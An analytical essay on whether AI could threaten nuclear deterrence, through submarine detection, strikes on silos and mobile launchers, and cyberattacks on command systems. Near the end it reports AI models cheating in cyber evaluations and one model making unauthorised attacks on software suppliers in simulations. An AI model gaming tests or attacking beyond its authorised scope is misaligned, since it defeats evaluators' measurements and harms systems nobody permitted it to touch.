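Radar can detect an aircraft from hundreds of kilometres away, but seawater blocks radar and other radio waves almost completely and light doesn't travel far through it, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels a long way underwater, but differences in temperature and salinity bend it, the seabed scatters it, and waves and shipping add noise. In the deep centre of the South China Sea, background noise varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by a further 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. According to Stefanick, variations like these can shorten a sonar's range more than decades of work on quieter submarines has.

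Modern submarines are quiet as well. Designers isolate the machinery from the hull so that its vibrations don't reach the water, and they shape propellers to make less noise. In 2009 two missile submarines, Britain's HMS Vanguard and France's Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic.

### What each sensor can detect

*Passive sonar* listens without making sound, so it does not give the searcher away. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away American sonars could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 km wide near Okinawa. An array towed behind a ship could detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km, and a long array on the seabed could detect one at 5 to 63 km. For a fast submarine, the range rose to as much as 49 km for the towed array and 90 km for the seabed array, but missile submarines on patrol have little need to travel fast.

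AI could help most by recognising a submarine's faint sound in background noise. If sound spread evenly in all directions, software that recognised a signal a tenth as strong would roughly triple the detection range. In water that traps sound in a layer, the gain could be larger. But noise in the Barents Sea has recently been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, which is enough to cancel a tenfold improvement in ten years. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) also found that warming seas are shortening the range of underwater listening in most of the areas it covered.

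Setting detection software to miss fewer submarines also makes it raise more false alarms. Better AI eases this tradeoff but doesn't remove it, and Stefanick reports that neural networks still do worse as the signal weakens. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, an improvement Sanchez calls "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

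*Active sonar* sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it works even on a silent submarine. In the Yellow Sea, one sonar has a range of about 3.5 to 5 km, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. A submarine can detect the pulse from much farther away and avoid the sonar. A navy can place several silent receivers away from the transmitter, which makes the receivers hard to locate, and AI could help combine their data. Such a network is easiest to run in waters the navy already controls.

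*Magnetic sensors* measure how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, usually from about a kilometre away. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. Some researchers claim that quantum sensors could reach 6 km, which would require 216 times the sensitivity. AI might help remove natural variations from the readings, but Stefanick points out that a more sensitive sensor would be easier to fool with decoys.

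Radar satellites cannot detect a submerged submarine directly, but they can sometimes detect the disturbance its wake makes on the surface. This works best when the submarine is fast and shallow and the wind is light. AI could learn to tell such wakes from natural patterns if it had enough examples. Stefanick finds no evidence that a radar satellite can reliably detect a slow, deep missile submarine without too many false alarms.

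According to Pimpale, lasers in orbit could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. But clouds cover 50 to 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, and AI cannot recover the light they block. The laser would also need a lot of power. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 km a second would need about 2,000 pulses a second to put three on an object 10 metres across. At one joule per pulse, scanning a single line this way takes 2 kilowatts. Scanning a strip 10 km wide, with lines 100 metres apart, would take about 200 kilowatts, and the laser could still miss a submarine between two lines.

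The strongest argument for AI is that it could combine these weak sensors. Suppose ten submarines are hidden in 8,300 patches of sea, and a sensor flags half the patches that contain a submarine and 1 per cent of the empty ones. It finds five submarines and raises about 83 false alarms. If a second, independent sensor must also flag a patch before it counts, the false alarms fall to about one, but the search finds only two or three submarines. AI could find more by weighing the strength of both readings instead of requiring two flags. It would still need sensors that fail for different reasons, and a good decoy might fool several at once.

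### A search sum, and why detection is not tracking

Suppose an underwater drone can detect a submarine up to 5 km away on either side and moves at 10 km/h. It sweeps a strip 10 km wide, or 2,400 km² a day. Sweeping 20 million km² of ocean every day would take about 8,300 drones. The number depends heavily on the detection range.

| Detection range on each side | Area one drone sweeps in a day | Drones needed for 20 million km² a day |
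|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 480 km² | 41,700 |
| 5 km | 2,400 km² | 8,300 |
| 10 km | 4,800 km² | 4,200 |
| 50 km | 24,000 km² | 830 |

Even a perfect sensor would miss some submarines, because they can move into water that a drone has just searched. In a random search, sweeping an area equal to the whole region once gives a 63 per cent chance of finding a given submarine. A 95 per cent chance takes three times as much searching, which would need about 25,000 drones with a detection range of 5 km.

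The drones would also need refuelling. A study from China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, or for about twelve and a half days. If each of 8,300 drones raised one false alarm every ten days, the fleet would raise 830 false alarms a day.

A rich state might still be able to afford all this, especially if AI made drones cheap to build. But an attacker needs to know where every submarine is when it strikes, and a detection goes out of date quickly. If a drone loses a submarine moving at 10 km/h, an hour later the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 310 km². After a day that area grows to 181,000 km², which would take the same drone 75 days to sweep.

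The drone could try to follow the submarine instead. Passive sonar usually gives only the direction of a sound, so a lone drone has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. It would have to be faster and more agile than the submarine while staying quiet, and most drones lack the endurance. Stefanick considers a relay, in which each drone calls another to take over before its power runs out. If drones could signal each other secretly over 10 km, which he thinks is a high estimate, covering 10 million km² would take about 100,000 of them. A signalling range of 50 km would reduce that to 4,000.

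His estimate assumes that the drones have to stay hidden. A state about to attack could let them use loud active sonar and report by radio from the surface, so it might need far fewer. But the noise would warn the other side, which could scatter its submarines or put the rest of its forces on alert.

### How the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines

A navy has found supposedly safe missile submarines before. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles had "important and under-appreciated success" during and after the Cold War, and that retaliatory forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe.

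The United States began to quieten its nuclear submarines early and put listening arrays on the seabed off its own coast and at the chokepoints between Soviet bases and the open ocean. Soviet submarines were louder, and many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, could follow Soviet boats throughout their patrols. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He was confident that the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet force at short notice, which is a weaker claim than saying it could destroy the whole force.

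The advantage began to shrink in the mid-1970s. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, told the Soviet Union how easily its submarines could be heard, and the Soviets obtained technology to make them quieter. Their later Akula attack submarines were about as hard to detect as America's Los Angeles class. Longer-range missiles also let Soviet missile submarines stay in protected waters near home, known as *bastions*. In 1986 the United States openly planned to send attack submarines into the bastions during a war, but by then the American submarines would have had to fight their way to their targets.

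The episode is evidence against assuming that missile submarines are always safe. Soviet submarines were vulnerable for a decade or more, and the Soviet Union needed spies to learn how vulnerable they were. A rival that used AI to improve its sonar might keep a similar secret. But the American lead depended on quieter submarines and favourable geography as well as better sonar. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an acoustic advantage over Russia or China. Using AI to improve sonar would replace only part of it.

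### Countermeasures and Stefanick's forecast

Making submarines quieter helps less than it used to, because further quieting makes little difference once a submarine is hard to hear above the background noise. The defender can instead confuse the search. A decoy can play a recording of a real submarine through a loudspeaker, and in shallow water the sound loses some of the detail that would expose the decoy. The Russian design bureau Rubin advertises Surrogat, a drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 km. Jammers can insert false targets into a satellite's radar image, though their operators need to know precisely where the satellite is. A light at the sea surface could blind an orbiting laser sensor.

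In a bastion, the defender can also search for intruding attack submarines. If its sensors are three times as likely per day to find an intruder as the intruder is to find a missile submarine, the defender will find its target first three times out of four. Adding sensors improves those odds. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead its pursuer past friendly sensors, which will detect it. The defender can add mines, aircraft and loud active sonar that a covert intruder could not use.

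Stefanick concludes that new technology will help protect missile submarines sooner and more cheaply than it will threaten them. Seabed sensors and short-range drones are easier to maintain near home than in distant waters. The defender can also train its AI on years of recordings from the same patch of sea. AI may improve decoys too, but he doesn't expect a revolution, since decoys that play a simple recording already work well.

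He judges that for the next 20 years the United States, Russia and China will all be able to keep some submarines safe enough to retaliate. The forecast assumes that sensors and software improve at roughly the same pace on both sides, which would not be true if one side had a large lead in AI. His points about noise, range and geography would still hold, because such a lead would not change the size of the ocean or make the submarines louder. His argument that defenders will benefit first is less secure, because the country that is behind might be unable to build equally good sensors.

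### Which fleets are most exposed

American missile submarines are the safest of the three. They are probably the quietest in the world and have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. They patrol without escorts, and Stefanick calls them essentially invulnerable at sea. Those in port are easy to find because they are visible from space.

He roughly estimates that Russia and China each operate their missile submarines in an area of about 3 million km². He imagines ten American attack submarines searching such an area for five missile submarines. Each searcher can detect a target within 10 km, raises no false alarms, meets no resistance and knows which part of the area each target is in. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180. The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, but a war over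 Taiwan would also require them for other tasks. To have a better chance, the United States would have to start following the missile submarines as they left port, before the war.

Russia's newer Borei-class submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. Geography is a bigger problem for Russia, since Finland's entry into NATO put alliance territory within 200 km of its most sensitive northern submarine bases.

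China's fleet is probably the most exposed. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated its Jin-class missile submarines as easier to detect than Russia's Akulas, though China says newer versions are quieter. To reach the open Pacific, China's submarines have to pass through straits where the United States and Japan have sensors. But James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began, because they were not loud enough. Sanchez finds no meaningful near-term threat to fleets that are "currently survivable", but it is less clear that China's is one of them.

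An American lead in AI would therefore threaten China's submarines much sooner than a Chinese lead would threaten America's. But China keeps most of its warheads on land.

### Recent claims and what would confirm them

People have long predicted that the oceans will become "transparent", leaving submarines easy to find. In Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015), the former submariner Bryan Clark expected new sensors and computing power to make submarines much easier to find. By 2023 he was also warning that better defences could stop American submarines from tracking Russian missile submarines, making the Russian submarines safer. In *Transparent Oceans* (2020), Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues thought that the task of hiding from future detection methods might prove "insuperable". More recently, Asia Times reported a forecast by David Stupples, a professor at City St George's, University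 of London, that AI and new sensors could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s.

China is investing heavily in undersea military power. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) calls its programme arguably the most consequential expansion of such power since the Cold War. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during an anti-submarine exercise near Vladivostok, according to Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. But sharing data in a planned exercise is much easier than finding an American missile submarine in the open Pacific.

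Chinese articles have claimed that an AI-based system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reply that this would require many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how the target sounds. The Guardian describes much of the news about submarine detection, most of it from China, as speculative.

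A navy's test of such a system on its own submarines would be convincing only if the system tracked a slow, deep boat for several weeks without being told where the boat started. A single detection, or success against a fast submarine near the surface, would be little evidence that the system could track a whole fleet.

Since navies would keep any success at finding submarines secret, outsiders would have to judge progress from what navies build and how they use their own submarines. A system covering an ocean would need many satellites that emit radar or laser pulses, or thousands of drones with ships and bases to service them, and rivals would notice either. A dense sensor network confined to the South China Sea would be weaker evidence of an ability to find missile submarines, because it could protect China's submarines without threatening America's in the Pacific.

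The clearest sign that missile submarines can be found might come from a government that had found its own in tests. The US Navy still ranks its next class of missile submarine above its other shipbuilding programmes. If the Navy began escorting missile submarines throughout their patrols or keeping them in protected waters near home, or if the US government moved warheads from submarines to land, that would suggest the US no longer believed its submarines could stay hidden at sea.

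## Whether AI can find and destroy land-based missiles

Even if an attacker could find all of Russia's or China's missile submarines, it would still have to destroy their missiles on land. It would know where the silos are but would have to hit each one precisely. Mobile launchers are easy to destroy but hard to find. AI could help much more with finding launchers than with hitting silos, because the United States had largely learned to hit silos before modern AI.

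### How accuracy exposed the silos

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better accuracy and better sensors have made nuclear arsenals much easier to destroy than they were during the Cold War. Their argument about silos depends on two distances. The *lethal radius* is how close a warhead has to explode to destroy the silo. The *median miss distance* is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. The textbook formula is:

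chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)²)

Scientific American (1983) put the lethal radius of a half-megaton warhead against an American Minuteman silo at roughly 300 metres. If the median miss distance is also 300 metres, the warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. The chance falls to 16 per cent at a median miss distance of 600 metres and rises to 94 per cent at 150 metres. A bigger warhead is a poor substitute for accuracy. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of explosive power, so doubling the radius takes a warhead eight times as powerful.

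In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their article, Lieber and Press report that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. By the formula, that is equivalent to a fivefold reduction in the median miss distance. They credit better submarine navigation and missile guidance. In *Survivability in the New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientist Christopher Clary adds another cause, a new American fuze that makes a warhead much more likely to destroy its target with about the same accuracy as before.

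Accuracy also makes it useful to aim several warheads at one silo. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, reports that virtually all American submarine warheads in 1985, and about a quarter of those on land-based missiles, would have exploded too far from a silo to destroy it. Such an explosion can destroy or deflect the next warhead, an effect strategists call *fratricide*. Lieber and Press calculate that no warheads would miss today, though some would still fail. The second warhead is then needed only if the first fails, and a warhead that fails before exploding does not interfere with the next one.

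Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate 200 silos. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, one warhead per silo would leave about 20 silos intact, and two would leave about two. Three per silo would have an 82 per cent chance of destroying all 200. Against China's roughly 340 silos, three warheads each would have a 71 per cent chance of destroying them all. That would use 1,020 warheads and leave the United States with about 750 deployed warheads for everything else, including deterring Russia. China could also launch its missiles on warning, before the warheads arrived.

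### A first strike with few deaths

A more accurate attacker can use smaller warheads. If the median miss distance in the earlier example fell to 75 metres, a warhead with an eighth of the explosive power would have the same 94 per cent chance of destroying the silo. Most local fallout comes from soil that an explosion near the ground draws into the air. In Lieber and Press's scenario, accurate low-yield weapons explode too high to produce much fallout but still close enough to destroy the silos. Far fewer civilians would die, which Ludvik thinks would make a first strike much more attractive in a crisis.

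According to Clary, French planners knew that the Soviet Union could destroy their silos, but they reasoned that this would take an attack large enough to justify retaliation. A strike that killed few civilians would weaken that reasoning. But it would still be a nuclear attack on French soil, and France's leaders might have to decide how to respond before they knew how many people had died.

### What AI could add against silos

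These gains came from navigation, guidance and fuzes. Even Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, who are sceptical of counterforce, concluded in 2016 that China should assume the United States had found or would find all Chinese silos and could destroy the missiles inside. AI cannot add much to this ability. It could make the weapons cheaper, as Pimpale expects, but the United States already has enough warheads to threaten China's silos.

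AI might matter more for conventional strikes than for nuclear ones. Ludvik thinks precise conventional weapons can already destroy silos, while Clary thinks this would be hard even for the United States, because few of its munitions are suitable. In a letter hosted by the American Physical Society, critics also call Lieber and Press's claims about conventional weapons too broad and unsupported. If AI made suitable munitions cheap and plentiful, an attacker could threaten silos without breaking the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

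Only the United States, Russia and China rely on silos at all, according to Clary. Every other nuclear state that keeps missiles on land depends mainly on moving and hiding them.

### The search for Scuds in 1991

Mobile launchers have a much better record of surviving attack. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers in desert that offered little cover. Clary reports that American aircrews saw 42 launches but attacked a target after only eight, and probably none of those attacks succeeded. In exercises before the war, crews had failed to hit a mobile launcher even when they had its exact coordinates.

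Clary uses a 2001 RAND study to explain why such hunts are difficult. Suppose a launcher's crew needs five minutes after firing to pack up and leave, and an aircraft learns the launcher's location one minute after the launch. The aircraft then has four minutes to get there, enough to fly almost 60 km, so it can guard about 11,000 km². Covering North Korea would take 11 aircraft on patrol and another 33 in transit or on the ground. Covering Pakistan would take 80 on patrol and another 240 in transit or on the ground, nearly half of India's ground-attack aircraft. If crews left after three minutes instead of five, each aircraft would have half as long to reach them, and the attacker would need four times as many aircraft.

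Cheap drones that could stay airborne for a long time would make such patrols more affordable. But an aircraft that responds to a launch is too late to stop a nuclear missile, so an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state has to find the launchers before they fire.

### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

An attacker that does not know exactly where a launcher is can aim several warheads to cover the whole area where it might be. Better tracking shrinks that area, so the attacker needs fewer warheads. Suppose a launcher can drive in any direction at 60 km/h, and one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km. The table shows the minimum number of warheads the attacker would need for one launcher and for all of China's roughly 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles.

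| Time from last sighting to impact | Area to cover | Warheads per launcher | Warheads for 130 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 79 km² | 1 | 130 |
| 10 minutes | 314 km² | 4 | 520 |
| 30 minutes | 2,830 km² | 36 | 4,680 |
| 60 minutes | 11,300 km² | 144 | 18,720 |

Heavy launchers need suitable roads, so the real numbers would be lower. But the area a launcher could be in grows with the square of both its speed and the time since it was sighted, so doubling either one quadruples the number of warheads required.

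The time in the table includes the warhead's flight. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes less. Even with perfect tracking up to the moment of launch, the attacker would therefore have to redirect its warheads in flight or fire from close by. If the attacker had located a launcher only roughly, it would need large warheads to cover the wide area where the launcher could be, so the scenario with few deaths would not apply.

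### Watching the roads from orbit

Radar satellites can track launchers at night and through cloud. But a satellite in low orbit has a target in view for only minutes, and the attacker then has to wait for another to pass over. Launchers can move during this gap, called the *revisit time*.

Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could observe, and concluded that the country's launchers are vulnerable to detection and attack. Ludvik calls the analysis impressive but thinks it could lead readers to overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers are. Lieber and Press acknowledge in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea.

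Seeing most of the roads may not be enough, even in North Korea. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the country's missile bases almost always include underground shelters for the launchers, and many are in narrow mountain valleys, where a ridge can block a satellite's view. Former US diplomat Joel Wit told The World (2019) that North Koreans know when American spy satellites pass overhead and can time their activities to confuse observers. More satellites would leave fewer gaps in coverage for them to exploit.

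In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, MacDonald tries to estimate how large a constellation of radar satellites would have to be to track missile launchers. He designed several constellations and ran random simulations to see how well they detected launchers. He then modelled how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's location and planned strikes to cover the area where it could be, for attacks on both a peer and a weaker adversary. Tracking required at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, and the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars.

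AI could make that price less of an obstacle. If costs fell tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts, the system would cost tens of billions of dollars, which the United States could afford. But MacDonald's more important finding is that states could defeat it with cheap or existing countermeasures. He concludes that radar satellites are unlikely to make mobile missiles much less secure.

### Nets, bunkers and attacks on satellites

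A net that reflects radar can hide a launcher parked or driving beneath it. A crew can wait under the net until a satellite passes, then leave. If similar vehicles use the same nets, trackers can also confuse them with the launcher, as can happen with tunnels.

A state can also give the attacker more targets. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) estimates that North Korea has about 60 nuclear weapons. The country has more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An attacker that could not tell which launchers had nuclear missiles would have to destroy them all. Adding launchers would be fairly cheap, since each is essentially a big lorry.

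The satellites are vulnerable. According to the critics' letter, networked sensors may become easier to disrupt with electronic warfare, and anti-satellite weapons will improve too. If the defender disabled half the satellites in an evenly spaced constellation, the revisit time would roughly double, so a moving launcher could be anywhere in an area four times as large. Disabling them would be a serious risk for the defender, because the attacker might treat the loss as the start of a war and strike at once.

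The letter mainly criticizes Lieber and Press for not comparing what hiders and finders could each do, and so not showing that finders would gain the edge. However, Lieber and Press rely on more than satellites. They also expect improvements in drones, ground sensors and signals interception, and in how quickly commanders receive the results. A net that hides a launcher from radar might not hide it from a ground sensor beside the road. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) similarly argues that the United States and others have a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

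The two sides disagree less about the largest arsenals. Lieber and Press accept that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge" and that the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their weapons, but they think weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle to do so. Ludvik thinks great powers can keep their forces highly survivable if they are willing to pay for it. An AI lead would therefore threaten North Korea or Pakistan sooner than Russia, and China's vulnerability would depend on how far behind it fell.

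### Telling a launcher from a lorry

The most direct use of AI is to identify which vehicles in an image are launchers. Clary doubts this can work well enough, because any system that finds launchers will also flag too many ordinary vehicles. He takes his error rates from the 2001 RAND study, which assumed software would recognise 80 per cent of moving launchers but also mistake 20 per cent of moving lorries and 5 per cent of moving cars for launchers.

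The RAND study also assumed that launchers spend only 10 per cent of their time moving, which would put about 13 of China's 130 launchers on the road at any moment. If 100,000 lorries were moving in the same regions, the software would flag about ten launchers and 20,000 lorries, more targets than any attacker could hit.

But image recognition has improved greatly since 2001. If AI reduced the error rate for lorries a thousandfold, to 0.02 per cent, the software would flag only 20 lorries along with the ten launchers. An attacker could strike all 30 vehicles. Clary's objection therefore depends on how good the software is, and a large lead in AI could overcome much of it.

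The attacker would still miss about three of the moving launchers. The other 117 would be parked, and a radar that detects movement could not find them. The attacker would need to find those launchers with other sensors or to have followed them to their hiding places. Better recognition therefore helps more with damage limitation than with a splendid first strike.

### Launchers destroyed in Iran

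The Iran wars of 2025 and 2026 suggest that militaries have become better at finding and destroying mobile missile launchers since 1991. Israel and the United States claim to have destroyed hundreds of Iranian ones. 38 North's *Eight Lessons for North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Forces* (March 2026) attributes this to impressive intelligence and the ability to operate inside Iranian airspace, and does not mention AI. The US military has worked on AI to analyse drone video since it set up Project Maven in 2017, so AI may well have helped, but the claimed losses do not show how much.

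The claims are also hard to interpret without knowing how many launchers Iran had hidden in the countryside and how many were still in bases when the attacks began, because destroying launchers in a known base is little evidence that the attackers could find dispersed ones. In July, 38 North still counted Iran, along with Iraq in 1991 and the Houthis in Yemen, among the cases in which dispersed mobile launchers had survived well, though the attackers appeared to have had more success in Iran. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* likewise judges that Iran's launchers and underground depots were too dispersed for the attackers to destroy them all.

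Even a much higher success rate would not have shown that the same methods could disarm Russia or China. Israel and the United States could search for launchers over many days and use each Iranian launch to locate more. Each launcher they destroyed reduced later attacks, so the campaign was useful even if it missed some. An attacker could not take that long or miss that many launchers against a nuclear state.

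It would also have to operate over much more territory and against stronger defences. China is nearly six times the size of Iran, and Russia about ten times. Clary estimates that defeating China's fighters and air-defence missiles would probably take the United States weeks, during which Chinese launchers could move in relative safety. Drones and aircraft could not watch the roads closely until those defences were defeated, so the attacker would depend much more on satellites.

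### Catching launchers before they disperse

A surprise attack could avoid some of these problems. A launcher sitting in a known garrison is as easy to locate as a silo and much easier to destroy. Clary notes that weapons accurate enough to threaten silos may also threaten bunkers and caves, so storing launchers underground may protect them less than it used to. 38 North calls North Korea's launchers highly survivable only once they have dispersed.

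An attacker might therefore gain more from keeping its preparations secret than from better tracking. The United States spent about a month assembling ships and aircraft before attacking Iran in 2026, which gave Iran time to disperse its launchers. A nuclear strike with already deployed missiles would not need such a build-up. After the Iran war, 38 North expects North Korea to be more tempted to send its launchers into the field early in a crisis, which would make them harder to find but could look to the United States or South Korea like preparation for an attack.

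## Whether AI can disable nuclear command and warning systems

An attacker that failed to find every launcher might still escape retaliation if the surviving crews never received an order to fire. That order depends on nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures that detect an attack and transmit launch orders. Strategists use *decapitation* to mean an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces.

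In the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and ground radars then track it. The warning system compares data from both because a fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to affect the other. If the president orders a response, communications links carry the order to bombers, silos and submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that this warning and command network includes 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, while Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 150.

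### Why these systems are hard to silence

Many of these systems duplicate one another. Suppose an order can travel by five independent routes, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one. The attacker's chance of blocking all five is 59 per cent, and with ten routes it falls to 35 per cent.

Some command posts might also survive a direct attack. According to Lalwani, some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to withstand a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The United States also has airborne command posts, such as the E-4B, a modified Boeing 747 that the president could use if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. When these aircraft fly at an altitude of 10 km, the curvature of the Earth hides them from ground radars more than about 410 km away.

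Old equipment gives some protection too. The Air Force received its first E-4 aircraft in the 1970s, and the planes that relay orders to submarines date from 1989. Winter-Levy notes that some parts of a command system may not use digital technology. Incompatibility between systems can also help. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, the US Air Force and Navy originally built incompatible systems that could reach only their own forces. This was inefficient, but an intruder in one network could not easily have moved into the other.

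The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command and warning equipment. The Congressional Budget Office expects the work, including maintenance, to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Defense officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems and want to use more commercial technology. The new equipment may be more secure, but it will probably contain more software and connections for an intruder to exploit.

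### Why cyberattack is the most plausible route

AI is little help against a deep bunker, because the attacker may know where it is and still be unable to destroy it. Winter-Levy thinks AI could make it easier to track mobile command posts, target airborne ones and attack warning satellites. But he considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and also the hardest to assess. Such an attack might disable warning sensors or stop launch orders from getting through.

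A shared software flaw can also defeat redundancy. If all five routes in the earlier example ran the same software, one flaw might let an attacker block them all, and the attacker's chance of success would be 90 per cent instead of 59. States therefore try to use different software and radio frequencies for different routes.

A cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, because the victim could repair its networks or switch to others. The value of a delay depends on which weapons the attacker is trying to destroy. A half-hour delay, the flight time of an intercontinental missile, could stop the victim from launching its silo-based missiles on warning or moving its mobile launchers out of their garrisons.

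The same delay would be almost useless against submarines at sea. In Stefanick's example, finding just five of them would probably take months, and the attacker would have to keep the victim's leaders out of contact for that whole time. A cyberattack therefore makes a disarming strike easier only if the attacker can also destroy the weapons before communications return.

### What AI could do to computer networks in 2026

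The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long a cyber task would take a human expert and how often an AI model can complete it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that the length of task that leading models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with AISI's previous estimate of every eight months. Two newer models then did better than either trend predicted. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests could not measure its limits.

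AISI also uses two simulated networks to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. One represents a company, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The other includes technology that controls industrial machinery. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had failed on this network, though it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones. A later version succeeded in three of ten attempts.

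OpenAI went further in September, when it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI based this on its own tests against targets that included a hardened web browser and operating system. It has restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

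### Why these results don't transfer directly

In AISI's simulations, the model starts with access to a small network, no defenders try to stop it, and it faces no penalty for setting off an alert. A real attacker would first have to get into a network that the victim has isolated from the internet, and then stay hidden. In July, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a high score may not always reflect the skill being tested.

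OpenAI's tests involved better-protected targets, but a browser is still much easier to study than a nuclear command network because anyone can obtain a copy and attack it thousands of times in private. An attacker may not know what software a rival's launch system runs, and if part of the system has no software, AI that finds software flaws is no help against that part.

Isolating systems from the internet doesn't fully protect them, though. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, point to Stuxnet, a US-Israeli cyberattack that succeeded against Iran's isolated nuclear facility at Natanz. Stuxnet only had to damage equipment, whereas an attack on nuclear command would have to work against several networks at once, at a chosen moment, and the attacker could lose cities if it failed.

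### Staying hidden until the attack

To strike at a chosen moment, an attacker would probably need access to the network beforehand. Suppose the defender has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the intruder or accidentally removing its access, for instance by replacing a computer. The access then has a 29 per cent chance of lasting two years. If the attacker needs access to three independent networks, its chance of keeping all three for two years is about 2.5 per cent. It could try to break in again whenever it lost access, but each attempt would add to the risk of discovery.

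The attacker cannot safely test its malware on the real network, so it has to practise on a model. Winter-Levy notes that this model would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system. AI could write the malware and test it against many possible versions of the network, but it could not determine which version was right.

Discovery of an intrusion could be dangerous, because the victim might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. US officials have said that an attack on American nuclear command would be highly escalatory. Using AI agents might add to this danger. In September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's own tests, however, found Astra more likely than its predecessor to stay within its authorised scope. A government trying to keep an intrusion secret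 would have to be confident that its agents would not attack anything else.

These risks might not stop a government from trying. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command system chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. Real leaders may be more cautious than players in a game, but these results are a reason not to assume they would leave such a flaw alone.

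### What AI offers the defender

A defender can use AI to search its own systems for flaws, with full access to the software and equipment, and can test repairs without alarming anyone. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon was adding AI to the cyber defences of its nuclear command systems, although AI in nuclear operations was not a priority overall. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear state to review its systems with AI in mind.

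How much this helps a lagging state depends on how far behind it is. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stayed that small, China could soon search its networks with tools as good as those an American attacker had used. A gap of several years would be more serious, because the attacker might find flaws that the defender's AI could not.

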